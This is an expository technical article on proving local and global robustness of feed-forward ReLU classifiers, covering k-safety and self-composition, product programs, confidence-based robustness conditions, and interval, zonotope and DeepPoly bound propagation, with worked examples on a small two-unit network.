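# Self-composition and product-program methods for verifying the local robustness of neural classifiers

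## What are safety, k-safety and self-composition?

A neural classifier is a function, learned from examples, that assigns one of a fixed list of labels to an input such as an image or a row of measurements. It is locally robust at a given input if no small change to that input changes the label. Testers can try only some of these changes because there are infinitely many, so the goal of robustness verification is a mathematical proof that covers them all. Some techniques for such proofs come from program verification, where researchers had long wanted to check claims that compare two runs of the same program. Self-composition and product programs each join a program to a copy of itself, so that a tool made for checking single runs can check a claim about a pair of runs.

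### The classifier and the claim

The classifiers considered here are feed-forward ReLU networks. Numbers pass from an input layer through hidden layers of units to an output layer, with no backward connections. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the result. In the hidden layers this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

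Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that sum to 1 by replacing each zᵢ with e^zᵢ divided by the sum of all the e^zⱼ. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls the largest of these numbers the "confidence". Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a proof about the label alone can ignore it.

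A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand. Call it the two-unit network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and the score of label A is

```
s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
```

The competing label, B, has a fixed score of 1, so the network predicts A if s exceeds 1 and B otherwise. For the input (0.7, 0.6), the two sums are 1.3 and 0.1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and s = 1.4. The prediction is A with a margin of 0.4, where the margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative on these inputs, so the unit that computes it always just adds the inputs. The network's only nonlinearity comes from the other unit, which outputs zero when x₂ exceeds x₁.

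Local robustness at a reference input x₀, with tolerance ε, is the statement

```
for every x′:  if ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε,  then label(x′) = label(x₀)
```

where ‖·‖ is some measure of distance. For the two-unit network a convenient measure is the largest change in any one coordinate. With x₀ = (0.7, 0.6) and ε = 0.1, the statement then covers every input with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. Two labels occur in the formula, which gives it the look of a claim about two runs, although x₀ never moves. Global robustness lets both inputs vary: every pair in a stated region whose members lie within ε of each other has to satisfy an agreement condition on the outputs.

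A verification method is sound if it never proves a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case, either with a proof or with a real counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness is possible in principle for ReLU networks. Their n units have at most 2ⁿ combinations of "zero" and "positive", and the network is linear within each combination, so a verifier could check them one at a time. Programs with loops and unbounded numbers have no such finite list, and no algorithm can decide all questions about them.

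### From one execution to several

The terms for classifying such claims come from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009). They model an execution as the sequence of states that a system passes through, and they make every execution infinite by having a finished program repeat its final state forever. For a network, Athavale and colleagues define an execution as the sequence of values that enter and leave each layer. The execution of the two-unit network on (0.7, 0.6) runs from the input through the sums 1.3 and 0.1 to the scores 1.4 and 1. The input determines the rest of the execution, so a statement about all executions is a statement about all inputs.

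An ordinary property is a set of executions, and a system has the property if all its executions belong to the set. A safety property forbids some bad event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can repair. Formally, every execution outside the set has a finite prefix m such that no execution beginning with m is in the set. For example, "the program never writes to the network after it has read a file" is a safety property, because a finite run containing a file read and then a network write violates it, however the run continues. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the answer may still come.

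Some requirements can't be judged from a single execution. For example, if a service must keep its mean response time over all executions below one second, whether a ten-second response is acceptable depends on how fast the other executions are. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of executions, each of which represents a whole system that meets the requirement.

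A k-safety property is a hyperproperty whose violations can always be demonstrated with at most k finite runs. Each run is the beginning of one of the system's executions, and every system that can produce all of these runs also violates the property. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate larger values of k with a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its executions. Detecting a violation may require k separate runs. A limit on mean response time is not k-safety for any k, because enough additional fast runs can always bring the average back within the limit.

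The standard example of 2-safety is noninterference, a confidentiality requirement that Goguen and Meseguer introduced. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) defines it as the requirement that a program's public outputs must not depend on its secret inputs. If two runs with equal public inputs and different secrets both finish, their public outputs must be equal. A single run that prints 7 cannot show a leak, but if a second run with the same public input prints 9, the two runs together prove one.

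Replacing "equal public inputs" in this requirement with "inputs within ε of each other", and "equal public outputs" with "equal labels", gives a simple form of global robustness. Generalised noninterference, a variant for nondeterministic systems, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Clarkson and Schneider point out that removing this third run can make a system that satisfies the property violate it. Removing runs never makes a system violate a safety hyperproperty, so generalised noninterference is not one, and the methods below do not apply to it. This problem does not arise for deterministic feed-forward networks, because each input has exactly one run.

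### Self-composition

Here is a program P with a public input `pub`, a secret input `sec` and a public output `out`:

```
t   := pub + sec
t   := 2 * t
out := t - 2 * sec
```

The secret passes through `t`, but the last line cancels it. To prove that P does not leak, write a second copy P′ with a fresh name for every variable and put it after the first:

```
t    := pub + sec
t    := 2 * t
out  := t - 2 * sec
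t'   := pub' + sec'
t'   := 2 * t'
out' := t' - 2 * sec'
```

The two halves share no variables, so running the six lines once amounts to running P twice independently. Noninterference of P becomes an ordinary claim about the composed program: if `pub = pub'` at the start, then `out = out'` at the end, whatever the secrets are. A verifier that follows the assignments derives `out = 2 * pub` and `out' = 2 * pub'`, so the claim holds. If the programmer had mistakenly written `out := t - sec`, the verifier would derive `out = 2 * pub + sec`. With both public inputs at 1 and the secrets at 0 and 1, the outputs would be 2 and 3, so a single execution of the composed program would show the leak.

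Barthe and colleagues named this construction self-composition. They also observed that the copies can run in sequence, in parallel, or in any other combination that meets certain conditions. Terauchi and Aiken then showed that the construction works for every 2-safety property of deterministic programs, including noninterference.

Clarkson and Schneider gave the general theorem. Let Sᵏ be the system whose states are k-tuples of states of S, so that each of its executions consists of k executions of S side by side. For every k-safety property K there is an ordinary safety property K* such that S satisfies K if and only if Sᵏ satisfies K*. The standard method for proving safety, which is to find an invariant (a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves), therefore also works for k-safety. This method is relatively complete, meaning that it can prove every true safety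 claim given the facts of arithmetic and logic that its steps rely on. By the theorem, the same is true for k-safety. How hard the invariant is to find depends heavily on how the copies are arranged.

### Product programs and the choice of interleaving

A short recursive program for whole-number division shows the difficulty. It comes from Cheng and Farzan (2025), in *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification*:

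```
div(n, d):
    if n < d: return 0
    else:     return div(n - d, d) + 1
```

The goal is to prove that div is monotone in n, meaning that if n ≤ n′, then div(n, d) ≤ div(n′, d). This 2-safety property compares two runs. Plain self-composition finishes div(n, d) before it starts div(n′, d), so only a summary of the first call is available when proving facts about the second. The summary must be exact, because n′ may equal n, and a looser summary would then allow div(n, d) > div(n′, d). An exact summary of the quotient q is q·d ≤ n < (q + 1)·d, which multiplies two unknowns, and Cheng and Farzan report that automated solvers cannot find it.

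The copies run in lockstep, one recursive call of each at a time, with n ≤ n′ and a divisor d ≥ 1. If n < d, the copy working on n returns 0, the smallest possible quotient. Otherwise n′ ≥ d as well, so both copies subtract d and recurse on smaller numbers that are still in order, since n − d ≤ n′ − d. Each copy then adds 1 to the result of its recursive call, which preserves the order of the results. The proof uses only additions and comparisons, without specifying what `div` computes.

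D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer (2022), in *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally*, give a general reason for placing corresponding steps of the two copies next to each other. A full description of what a program computes is usually much stronger than the relation one wants between two runs, and therefore harder to prove. With the steps aligned, the proof can pass a simple relation such as "these variables are equal" from one pair of steps to the next, without recording what either copy did on its own.

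A product program contains both copies with their steps interleaved. According to Cheng and Farzan, strict lockstep products first appeared in compiler validation, which checks that a translated program behaves like the original. *Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, 2011) then combined lockstep with self-composition, so that the copies move together where their steps correspond and separately elsewhere.

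The right interleaving depends on the property as well as on the program. Lockstep is useless for proving that n = 2n′ implies div(n, d) ≥ 2·div(n′, d) for the same `div`, because the copy working on n makes about twice as many calls. Two of its calls have to be paired with each call of the other copy, and changing the factor from 2 to 5 would require a different product. The claim that n″ = n + n′ implies div(n″, d) ≥ div(n, d) + div(n′, d) involves three runs and is more awkward still. With d = 3, n = 9 and n′ = 6, the copies working on n″, n and n′ subtract d five, three and two times. The five steps have to match the three and the two in succession. With loops, one can cut the longest computation into two consecutive pieces. Recursive calls cannot be cut this way, so Cheng and Farzan combine the two shorter computations instead. They nest the two-step computation inside the three-step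 one, so that the pair looks like a single five-step recursion, and run it in lockstep with the third copy.

Recursion adds a further constraint. A recursive program keeps its unfinished calls on one stack, and the most recent call must return first. If two recursive programs interleave freely, one may return from a call while a later call in the other is still open. The combined program then needs two stacks, so verifiers for ordinary recursive programs cannot take it as input. Cheng and Farzan therefore allow only interleavings in which all calls and returns nest properly. They build products from two ingredients, lockstep at chosen speeds and nesting, which a user can specify in a line. Nearly all of their 103 benchmark problems can be solved with some product of this kind. In these experiments the user supplies the interleaving, because they judged that an automatic search would require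 too much computation to scale. The result is therefore good evidence that suitable products exist and that standard tools can finish the proof, but weaker evidence that the whole task can be automated.

Some cases also cannot be solved by any interleaving. D'Osualdo and colleagues consider an operation `op` that is known only to be deterministic and to satisfy op(a, b) = op(b, a). One program computes x = op(a, b) and then op(x, x). The other computes x = op(a, b), y = op(b, a) and then op(x, y). The results are equal, but the first program makes two calls and the second makes three, so any pairing leaves over a call about which nothing is known on its own. The proof has to match op(a, b) in the first program with both op(a, b) and op(b, a) in the second, and D'Osualdo and colleagues devised a new program logic that permits this.

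Two copies of the same feed-forward network are much easier to align because they have the same layers in the same order, and every execution passes through each layer once. They can therefore always run in lockstep, with no need to search for a schedule. A ReLU unit can still output zero in one copy and a positive value in the other, as happens in the two-unit network whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ in only one of the two inputs.

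## Is local robustness a property of one execution or of two?

To compare robustness with noninterference, write a classifier's input as a sum x + p of a clean input x and a perturbation p. The clean input corresponds to the public input, the perturbation to the secret, and the label to the public output. Noninterference becomes the requirement that the label must not depend on the perturbation:

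```
for all x, p, p′:  if ‖p‖ ≤ ε/2 and ‖p′‖ ≤ ε/2,
                   then label(x + p) = label(x + p′)
```

The size limit is an addition, since a program normally has to protect every secret. If the limit is ε/2, the two perturbed inputs are at most ε apart. Conversely, any two inputs at most ε apart can each be reached by perturbing their midpoint by at most ε/2. A box contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so on a box the requirement is the same as global robustness with tolerance ε.

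The correspondence has one gap. Equality of public inputs divides runs into separate groups, and noninterference compares only runs within the same group. Robustness replaces equality with closeness, which doesn't form such groups, since 0.1 may be close to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3 although 0.1 and 0.3 are not close. This doesn't matter for local robustness, which has only one clean input, but it makes the plain definition of global robustness useless for a classifier with more than one label.

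### Removing the second run

Let x₀ be a fixed clean input and ε the maximum perturbation size. The inputs within ε of x₀ form the ball around x₀, which is a box when distance means the largest change in any one coordinate. The claim about pairs, that any two inputs in the ball have the same label, is equivalent to the claim that every input in the ball has the same label as x₀. The first claim implies the second because x₀ can be one member of the pair. The second implies the first because if x′ and x″ both have the label of x₀, they have the same label as each other.

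One run of the network on x₀ gives its label, c. After that, the verifier only has to prove

```
for every x′:  if ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε,  then label(x′) = c
```

where c is a constant. A single run that starts in the ball and ends in a different label refutes this claim, so it is an ordinary safety property. For the two-unit network at (0.7, 0.6) with ε = 0.1, c is A and the proof is short. The score s always equals the larger of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁. Since x₁ is at least 0.6 in the ball, s is at least 1.2, which is above B's score of 1.

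The reduction depends on running the network at x₀ first. Without that run, another run that ends in label B does not show a violation, because B may be the label of the whole ball. "The network gives a single label throughout this ball" is therefore a 2-safety property of an unknown network, and it becomes a safety property once the label at the centre is available. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, distinguishes between requiring every input in the ball to receive a specified label and requiring only that they all receive the same one. Evaluating the network at the centre does not always reduce the second version to the first, because, as Wurm points out, a computer may be unable to determine exactly which score is largest with some activation functions, such as those involving exponentials. ReLU networks with rational weights and inputs do not have this problem.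 Where exact evaluation is impossible, a verifier can still try each possible label in turn, solving one single-run problem per label.

The argument relies on transitivity, which approximate equality of numbers lacks. Suppose the outputs of any two inputs in the ball must differ by at most δ. Even if every output lies within δ of the output at the centre, two outputs on opposite sides of it can differ by 2δ. In the two-unit network, for example, s stays within 0.2 of its central value of 1.4 over the ball around (0.7, 0.6), but it is 1.2 at (0.6, 0.5) and 1.6 at (0.8, 0.5), a difference of 0.4. To guarantee δ for all pairs by comparison with the centre, the verifier has to prove that every output lies within δ/2 of the central one. This stricter claim can fail even when the claim about pairs is true, for instance when the centre has the smallest output in the ball. The verifier can avoid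 this problem by bounding the output from above and below, because all pairs differ by at most δ exactly when the largest output minus the smallest is at most δ. Each of these extremes is a property of single runs.

Many definitions of numerical robustness compare the output at each nearby input with the output at the centre. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call a network robust around a point if every input within ε of that point has an output within δ of the output there. Wurm encodes such a condition with two copies of the network and fixes the first copy's input at the centre. The first copy therefore always computes the same output, and a constant could replace it.

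### How researchers classify the two properties

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, call robustness at a fixed input a trace property, which a single execution can violate, and robustness for all inputs a two-safety property. Athavale and colleagues (2024) made the same distinction, as did Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, explain it by the number of variable inputs in each definition, which is one for local robustness and two for global robustness. The underlying reason appears in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023). A fixed reference point has a known class, so one further run is enough to check a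 suspected counterexample, whereas two arbitrary inputs form a counterexample only as a pair.

Seshia and colleagues also give a global formula in which the network runs only once. It requires that, for every input x and every small perturbation p, the label of x + p is not in a set of wrong labels for x. If someone could write down the correct label of every x, this would be an ordinary safety property over the whole input space. However, they consider a formal specification very hard, if not impossible, to write for tasks that imitate human perception. The second run supplies the network's own label for x in place of the missing correct one. A proof of global robustness therefore shows that the network's labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

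Whether a property is local or global does not determine how many runs it involves. Cordeiro and colleagues use "hyper-properties" for requirements that apply to any input. They place local robustness in a separate group of geometric properties, together with local equivalence, which requires two different networks to give similar outputs on the same input. Local equivalence therefore compares two runs even though it is local. A minimum confidence for every prediction applies to all inputs, yet Athavale and colleagues gave it in 2024 as an example of ordinary safety, which concerns single runs. A property needs a second run when the standard for one run comes from another run that also varies.

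The sources seem to disagree about how much harder this makes verification. According to Seshia and colleagues, two-safety properties are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary ones, while the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues describes them as notoriously more computationally demanding. A result by Wurm helps reconcile the two statements. For ReLU networks and coordinate-wise distance, robustness at a fixed input belongs to co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Such a proof lists whether each ReLU unit outputs zero or a positive value, and names the output condition that fails. With these choices fixed, the network is linear, so a linear program can confirm that a violating input exists. A disagreement between two runs has a proof of the same form that is twice as long, so plain global robustness also belongs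 to co-NP. In practice, though, a search on a network with n units may face 4ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ, and the inputs range over a whole region, in which many more units can switch between zero and positive than in a small ball.

### Why plain global robustness is impossible

Any two inputs x and y in a box can be connected by a sequence of points along a straight line, with consecutive points at most ε apart. Global robustness requires each point to have the same label as the one before it, so x and y must have the same label. Since this holds for every x and y, a globally robust classifier gives one label to the whole box.

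The box can be replaced by any connected region. If a chain of such steps from x can reach an input, it can also reach every input of the region within ε of that one. The reachable inputs are therefore at least ε away from any unreachable ones. A connected region cannot be split into two nonempty parts separated by such a gap, so every input in the region is reachable from x.

In the two-unit network, (0, 0) has s = 0 and label B, while (1, 1) has s = 2 and label A. On a walk along the diagonal in steps of 0.1, the label changes between (0.5, 0.5), where s = 1, and (0.6, 0.6), where s = 1.2. A smaller ε does not prevent this change, because (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε) have different labels for every positive ε that keeps the second point in the square.

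*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) states the same fact in terms of local robustness, which cannot hold at every point unless the model is degenerate. Every classifier that assigns at least two labels on a connected region violates the plain definition, so *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) understates the problem when it calls that definition too strong because most real networks are likely to violate it.

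Regions with gaps are an exception. If one input is a category, such as type of employment, different categories can be far apart under the chosen distance, so that no chain of small steps connects them. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues described two earlier fairness verifiers that divide the input space along categorical features in this way. The label still cannot change within any part, so the continuous inputs alone cannot affect the decision.

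Exact ties are another exception. Boetius and Leue count two outputs as agreeing if they share a top-scoring label, so a tie between A and B agrees with both. Agreement is therefore not transitive, and a classifier could separate A from B by a band of ties wider than ε. Training is unlikely to produce such a band, but researchers can build one deliberately.

### Conditions that a useful classifier can satisfy

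*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that researchers have not agreed on a definition of global robustness. Several proposals exempt inputs near a boundary between labels, so that a chain of nearby inputs does not force every input in it to have the same label. Leino and colleagues add an output ⊥ for when the classifier declines to answer. Two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label unless at least one of them receives ⊥. A classifier that always outputs ⊥ would satisfy this definition, so the definition is useful only when combined with a requirement for correct answers on real data.

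For example, the two-unit network's score s changes by at most 0.2 between inputs within ε = 0.1 of each other. Let the classifier answer A if s is above 1.1, B if s is below 0.9, and ⊥ otherwise. If two inputs get the answers A and B, their scores differ by more than 0.2, so the inputs are more than 0.1 apart and the condition holds.

Athavale and colleagues use the confidence of the prediction instead of an additional output. With a confidence threshold τ, their original condition from 2024 and the weaker one from 2026 are as follows, for all x and y in the region:

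```
asymmetric:  if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε  and  conf(x) > τ,
             then label(x) = label(y)

symmetric:   if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε  and  conf(x) > τ  and  conf(y) > τ,
             then label(x) = label(y)
```

The asymmetric condition amounts to local robustness at every input whose confidence exceeds τ. The symmetric condition requires only that two inputs be more than ε apart if both have confidence above τ and their labels differ. If every prediction with confidence at most τ counts as ⊥, the symmetric condition is the same as the condition of Leino and colleagues.

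To motivate the weaker, symmetric condition, Athavale and colleagues describe a picture of a dog that the network classifies as a dog with 95% confidence. After a few pixels are changed, the network classifies it as a cat with 60% confidence. This violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric condition with τ = 0.8. If the system rejects every prediction below 80% confidence, nobody will act on the wrong answer. The choice between the two conditions therefore depends on what the system does with low-confidence predictions. Neither condition prevents a perturbation from lowering the confidence below τ, so an attacker may be able to force a rejection.

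The asymmetric condition implies the symmetric one. Two inputs violate the symmetric condition if they are close, both confidently classified, and labeled differently, and any such pair also violates the asymmetric condition. The implication still holds if the symmetric condition has a higher threshold, because raising τ only removes pairs that could violate it.

Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different labels lie more than 2ε apart if both are locally robust with tolerance ε. Otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both inputs and would need both labels. Under the asymmetric condition all confident inputs are locally robust, so on a box the symmetric condition holds even with tolerance 2ε.

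The converse is false, as Athavale and colleagues show with a classifier that has a single input x. One label has score x and the other has score 0, so the label changes at x = 0. Confidence exceeds 0.75 when |x| > ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore more than 2.19 apart, and the symmetric condition holds for τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. The asymmetric condition fails for the same values because x = 1.1 has confidence just above 0.75 and x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, has the other label. For this classifier, the asymmetric condition holds up to ε = ln 3 and the symmetric one up to 2 ln 3, so the factor of two from the midpoint argument cannot be improved.

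For any threshold τ above 0.5, every ReLU network satisfies the asymmetric condition if ε is small enough. When the predicted label has probability above τ, every other label has probability below 1 − τ, so the margin exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)). If no margin changes by more than L per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of ln(τ/(1 − τ))/L. This distance shrinks to zero as τ approaches 0.5. With two labels, a threshold of exactly 0.5 exempts only ties, and the impossibility argument applies almost unchanged.

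A weakness of both conditions is that multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes confidence without changing the labels. In the two-unit network, s lies between 0 and 2 and the competing score is 1, so confidence never exceeds 0.74. With τ = 0.75, both conditions hold for every ε because no input is confident. If both scores are multiplied by 10, confidence exceeds 0.75 wherever s differs from 1 by more than 0.11. With ε = 0.1, the asymmetric condition then fails, because (0.58, 0.58) gets label A with confidence 0.83 and (0.48, 0.48) gets label B with confidence 0.60. The symmetric condition still holds, because confident inputs with different labels differ in s by more than 0.21, and s cannot change by more than 0.2 over a distance of 0.1. A proof of either condition therefore means little unless we also know how many realistic inputs exceed the threshold.

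*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) looks for the smallest confidence threshold at which a given class is robust. A targeted version of the definition forbids only changes to one particular class, for cases where some misclassifications are acceptable.

Another repair limits how far the outputs may move instead of comparing labels. Fukuda and colleagues require that one chosen output differ by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. The output can therefore change by up to kδ over a chain of k steps, so it need not be constant. This suits networks that produce a number, such as the adaptive cruise controller they mention, whose commands should not jump when the sensor readings barely change. Labels can still flip near a decision boundary. But if the limit holds for every score, no margin changes by more than 2δ, so an input with a margin above 2δ keeps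 its label when it changes by at most ε. This is the asymmetric condition with the margin as the measure of confidence.

A Lipschitz condition, which Boetius and Leue also formalise, limits the change in output to a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. *Robustness of Neural Networks* requires such a bound only for most pairs, with at least a chosen probability under the input distribution.

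### Covering a region with single-run proofs

Global robustness is a claim about pairs of inputs, but a finite number of local proofs can sometimes establish it. Suppose that finitely many balls of radius r cover a region and that the classifier is locally robust at the centre of each ball with tolerance r + ε. Let x and y be two inputs in the region at most ε apart. Then x is within r of some centre c, and y is within r + ε of c, so the classifier gives x and y the same label as c.

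For the two-unit network with r = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the balls are squares with sides of 0.1, and 100 of them cover the input space. The square centred on (0.75, 0.55) passes the test because x₁ is at least 0.6 throughout the enlarged square, which makes s at least 1.2. The square centred on (0.45, 0.55) fails because its enlarged version contains both (0.3, 0.4), labelled B, and (0.6, 0.7), labelled A. At least one square had to fail, since the full test can succeed on a connected region only if the classifier is constant there.

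A confidence condition removes this obstacle. For each ball, the verifier proves either that the centre is robust with tolerance r + ε or that no input in the ball has confidence above τ. Both are claims about single runs. Proving one of them for every ball implies the asymmetric condition, because every confident input then lies in a ball whose centre is robust with tolerance r + ε. The method loses a little precision. If a ball contains a confident input, everything within r + ε of the centre lies within 2r + ε of that input, so the test is certain to succeed if the asymmetric condition holds with tolerance 2r + ε instead of ε. Smaller balls reduce this loss. For the symmetric condition, all confident inputs within r + ε of each ball's centre must share a label, which the verifier can find by trying the labels one at a time.

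So even global robustness can in principle be verified without a second run, at least when the property holds with some margin. The difficulty is the number of balls. With coordinate-wise distance, covering the unit box in d dimensions takes (1/(2r))ᵈ balls of radius r when 1/(2r) is a whole number, which is 10ᵈ for r = 0.05. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance, has five inputs and would need 100,000 balls, each with its own proof. The largest input space in the 2026 experiments of Athavale and colleagues has 561 dimensions and would need 10⁵⁶¹ balls.

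Even with larger balls, the cover needs at least 2ᵈ of them whenever r is below one half, because any two corners of the box differ by 1 in at least one coordinate and so cannot lie in the same ball. For 561 dimensions, that is more than 10¹⁶⁸ balls. Boxes with unequal sides can reduce the number of pieces if the label depends on only a few coordinates, since the others then need no division. A two-run proof avoids the enumeration by letting both inputs vary over the whole region in a single query.

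Cordeiro and colleagues question whether a specification should cover the whole region. They argue that a network in normal operation receives only inputs from the data manifold, the small part of the input space that resembles real data, and that there is no reason to demand anything elsewhere. The usual substitute for the manifold is a set of small balls around the training inputs, which makes the specification one of local robustness again. Boetius and Leue object that a network in use is highly likely to receive inputs that are not close to any known input, and local proofs provide no guarantee for these. The dispute is hard to settle because the manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition, as Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

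## How do interval and abstract-interpretation methods prove local robustness?

A verifier first runs the network on the reference input x₀ to obtain its label c. A local robustness proof then has to cover only one more execution, which may start anywhere in the ball around x₀. To handle all the starting points together, the verifier encloses the ball in a simple shape, computes a second shape that contains every value the first layer can produce from it, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. If the margin of c over every other label is positive throughout the final shape, no input in the ball changes the label.

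This procedure is an example of abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis in which a program runs on sets of values instead of single values. An analysis represents these sets with a family of shapes, such as boxes, called its abstract domain. Each kind of program step has a rule for turning one shape into the next, and the rule is sound if the new shape contains every value that the step can produce. If every rule is sound, so is the whole proof. However, the shapes usually also contain values that no input produces, which can make a margin look negative when it is not. Urban (2024), in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, therefore distinguishes only two outcomes, a proof and an alarm that may be false.

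### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. A weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower bounds and inputs with negative weights are at their upper bounds, and largest in the opposite case. A ReLU unit turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Take the two-unit network at the centre (0.65, 0.3) with ε = 0.1. The centre has s = 1.3 and label A. In the ball, x₁ lies in [0.55, 0.75] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4], which gives

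```
x₁ + x₂  in [0.75, 1.15]
x₁ − x₂  in [0.15, 0.55]
s        in [0.90, 1.70]
```

Both sums are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged. The proof still fails because the interval for s extends down to 0.90, which is below label B's score of 1.

No input in the ball has a score of 0.90. The first sum equals 0.75 only when x₂ = 0.2, and the second equals 0.15 only when x₂ = 0.4. In the real network x₂ cancels, so s = 2x₁, which lies between 1.1 and 1.5. The interval for each sum is exact, but adding the intervals allows combinations that cannot occur, because both sums depend on the same x₁ and x₂.

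The error tends to grow with depth. Urban gives the example of a network with two inputs in [0, 1], in which the first two units compute t + 4 and t/2 + 3, where t is the sum of the inputs. Their difference is t/2 + 1, which lies between 1 and 2, but subtracting the intervals [4, 6] and [3, 4] gives [0, 3]. One layer later, the intervals for the two output scores are [0, 10] and [−4, 4]. The analysis raises an alarm because these intervals overlap, although the real ranges, [2, 8] and [−1, 1], do not.

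### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of the shared inputs. It describes each neuron as a centre plus a sum of terms, each of which is a coefficient times a variable between −1 and 1. The variables are common to all neurons. Each variable, together with its coefficients in all the neurons, is called a generator. For the same ball, with e₁ and e₂ between −1 and 1,

```
x₁       = 0.65 + 0.1·e₁
x₂       = 0.30 + 0.1·e₂
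x₁ + x₂  = 0.95 + 0.1·e₁ + 0.1·e₂
x₁ − x₂  = 0.35 + 0.1·e₁ − 0.1·e₂
s        = 1.30 + 0.2·e₁
```

The verifier computes a neuron's range by adding the absolute values of its coefficients, then taking that sum above and below the centre. Here this gives the exact range of s, [1.1, 1.5], and the proof succeeds.

Weighted sums of zonotopes are always exact, because the verifier only has to apply the weights to the centres and coefficients. ReLU units whose input range does not cross zero are exact too: they either pass the expression on unchanged or replace it with 0. An unstable ReLU, whose input z has a range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, bends at zero, and no single linear expression can follow it. The usual rule replaces it with a line and a new generator for the error:

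```
ReLU(z)  →  λ·z + μ + μ·e_new,   where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λ·l/2
```

The rule is sound because ReLU(z) − λ·z stays between 0 and 2μ over the whole range of z, with a value of 0 at z = 0 and 2μ at both ends.

The ball around (0.7, 0.6) with ε = 0.1 contains such a unit, since x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. Then λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.0375, and the score becomes

```
s = 1.4125 + 0.175·e₁ + 0.025·e₂ + 0.0375·e₃
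```

with a range of [1.175, 1.65]. The real range is [1.2, 1.6], so the approximation costs little here.

The approximation loses more precision over a large region. Athavale and colleagues propagate the whole unit square through this network and obtain [0, 3] for s, the same range that intervals give, while the real range is [0, 2]. Their example uses a coefficient of 0.5 for the new generator, which is sound but twice as large as the rule above requires. With a coefficient of 0.25, the range is [0, 2.5].

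Even then, the expression for the second unit goes down to −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. For a single unit, an interval can thus be tighter than a zonotope. A verifier can store both and use the tighter bound.

### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, give each neuron a linear function that is never above its value and another that is never below it. For a weighted sum, both functions are the sum itself. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], Urban gives DeepPoly's rules as

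```
upper:  ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
lower:  ReLU(z) ≥ z   if u > −l
        ReLU(z) ≥ 0   otherwise
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is whichever of the two candidates leaves the smaller area between the bounds.

These functions are written in terms of the previous layer, so the verifier works backwards to obtain numbers, a process called back-substitution. To find a lower bound for a score, it takes the score's formula and replaces each neuron with its lower function if the coefficient is positive, or with its upper function if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then finds the result's smallest value over the ball. At (0.7, 0.6) the second unit has u > −l, so its lower function is x₁ − x₂. Substituting gives s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≥ 1.2, which is the exact minimum. The upper bound is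 1.65, the same as with the zonotope.

Urban uses a longer version of her network to show what the lower and upper functions add. Its scores are

```
A = 1.5·t + 2 − 2·r
B = r,   where r = ReLU(t − 1) and t lies in [0, 2]
```

A simpler method, symbolic propagation, writes every neuron as a linear expression in the inputs but treats the output of each unstable ReLU as a new, independent variable. Its only constraint on r is therefore that r lies in [0, 1], which gives overlapping ranges of [0, 5] for A and [0, 1] for B. DeepPoly also uses the upper bound r ≤ t/2. Substituting it gives A ≥ 0.5·t + 2 ≥ 2, while B is at most 1, so the label is always A.

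Comparing separate ranges for A and B proves a margin of only 1. A verifier can prove a tighter bound by treating the margin A − B as one more neuron. The margin is 1.5·t + 2 − 3·r. Substituting the upper bound r ≤ t/2 cancels the terms in t before the verifier takes any minimum, just as x₂ cancelled in the zonotope. This leaves a lower bound of 2, which is the margin's exact minimum.

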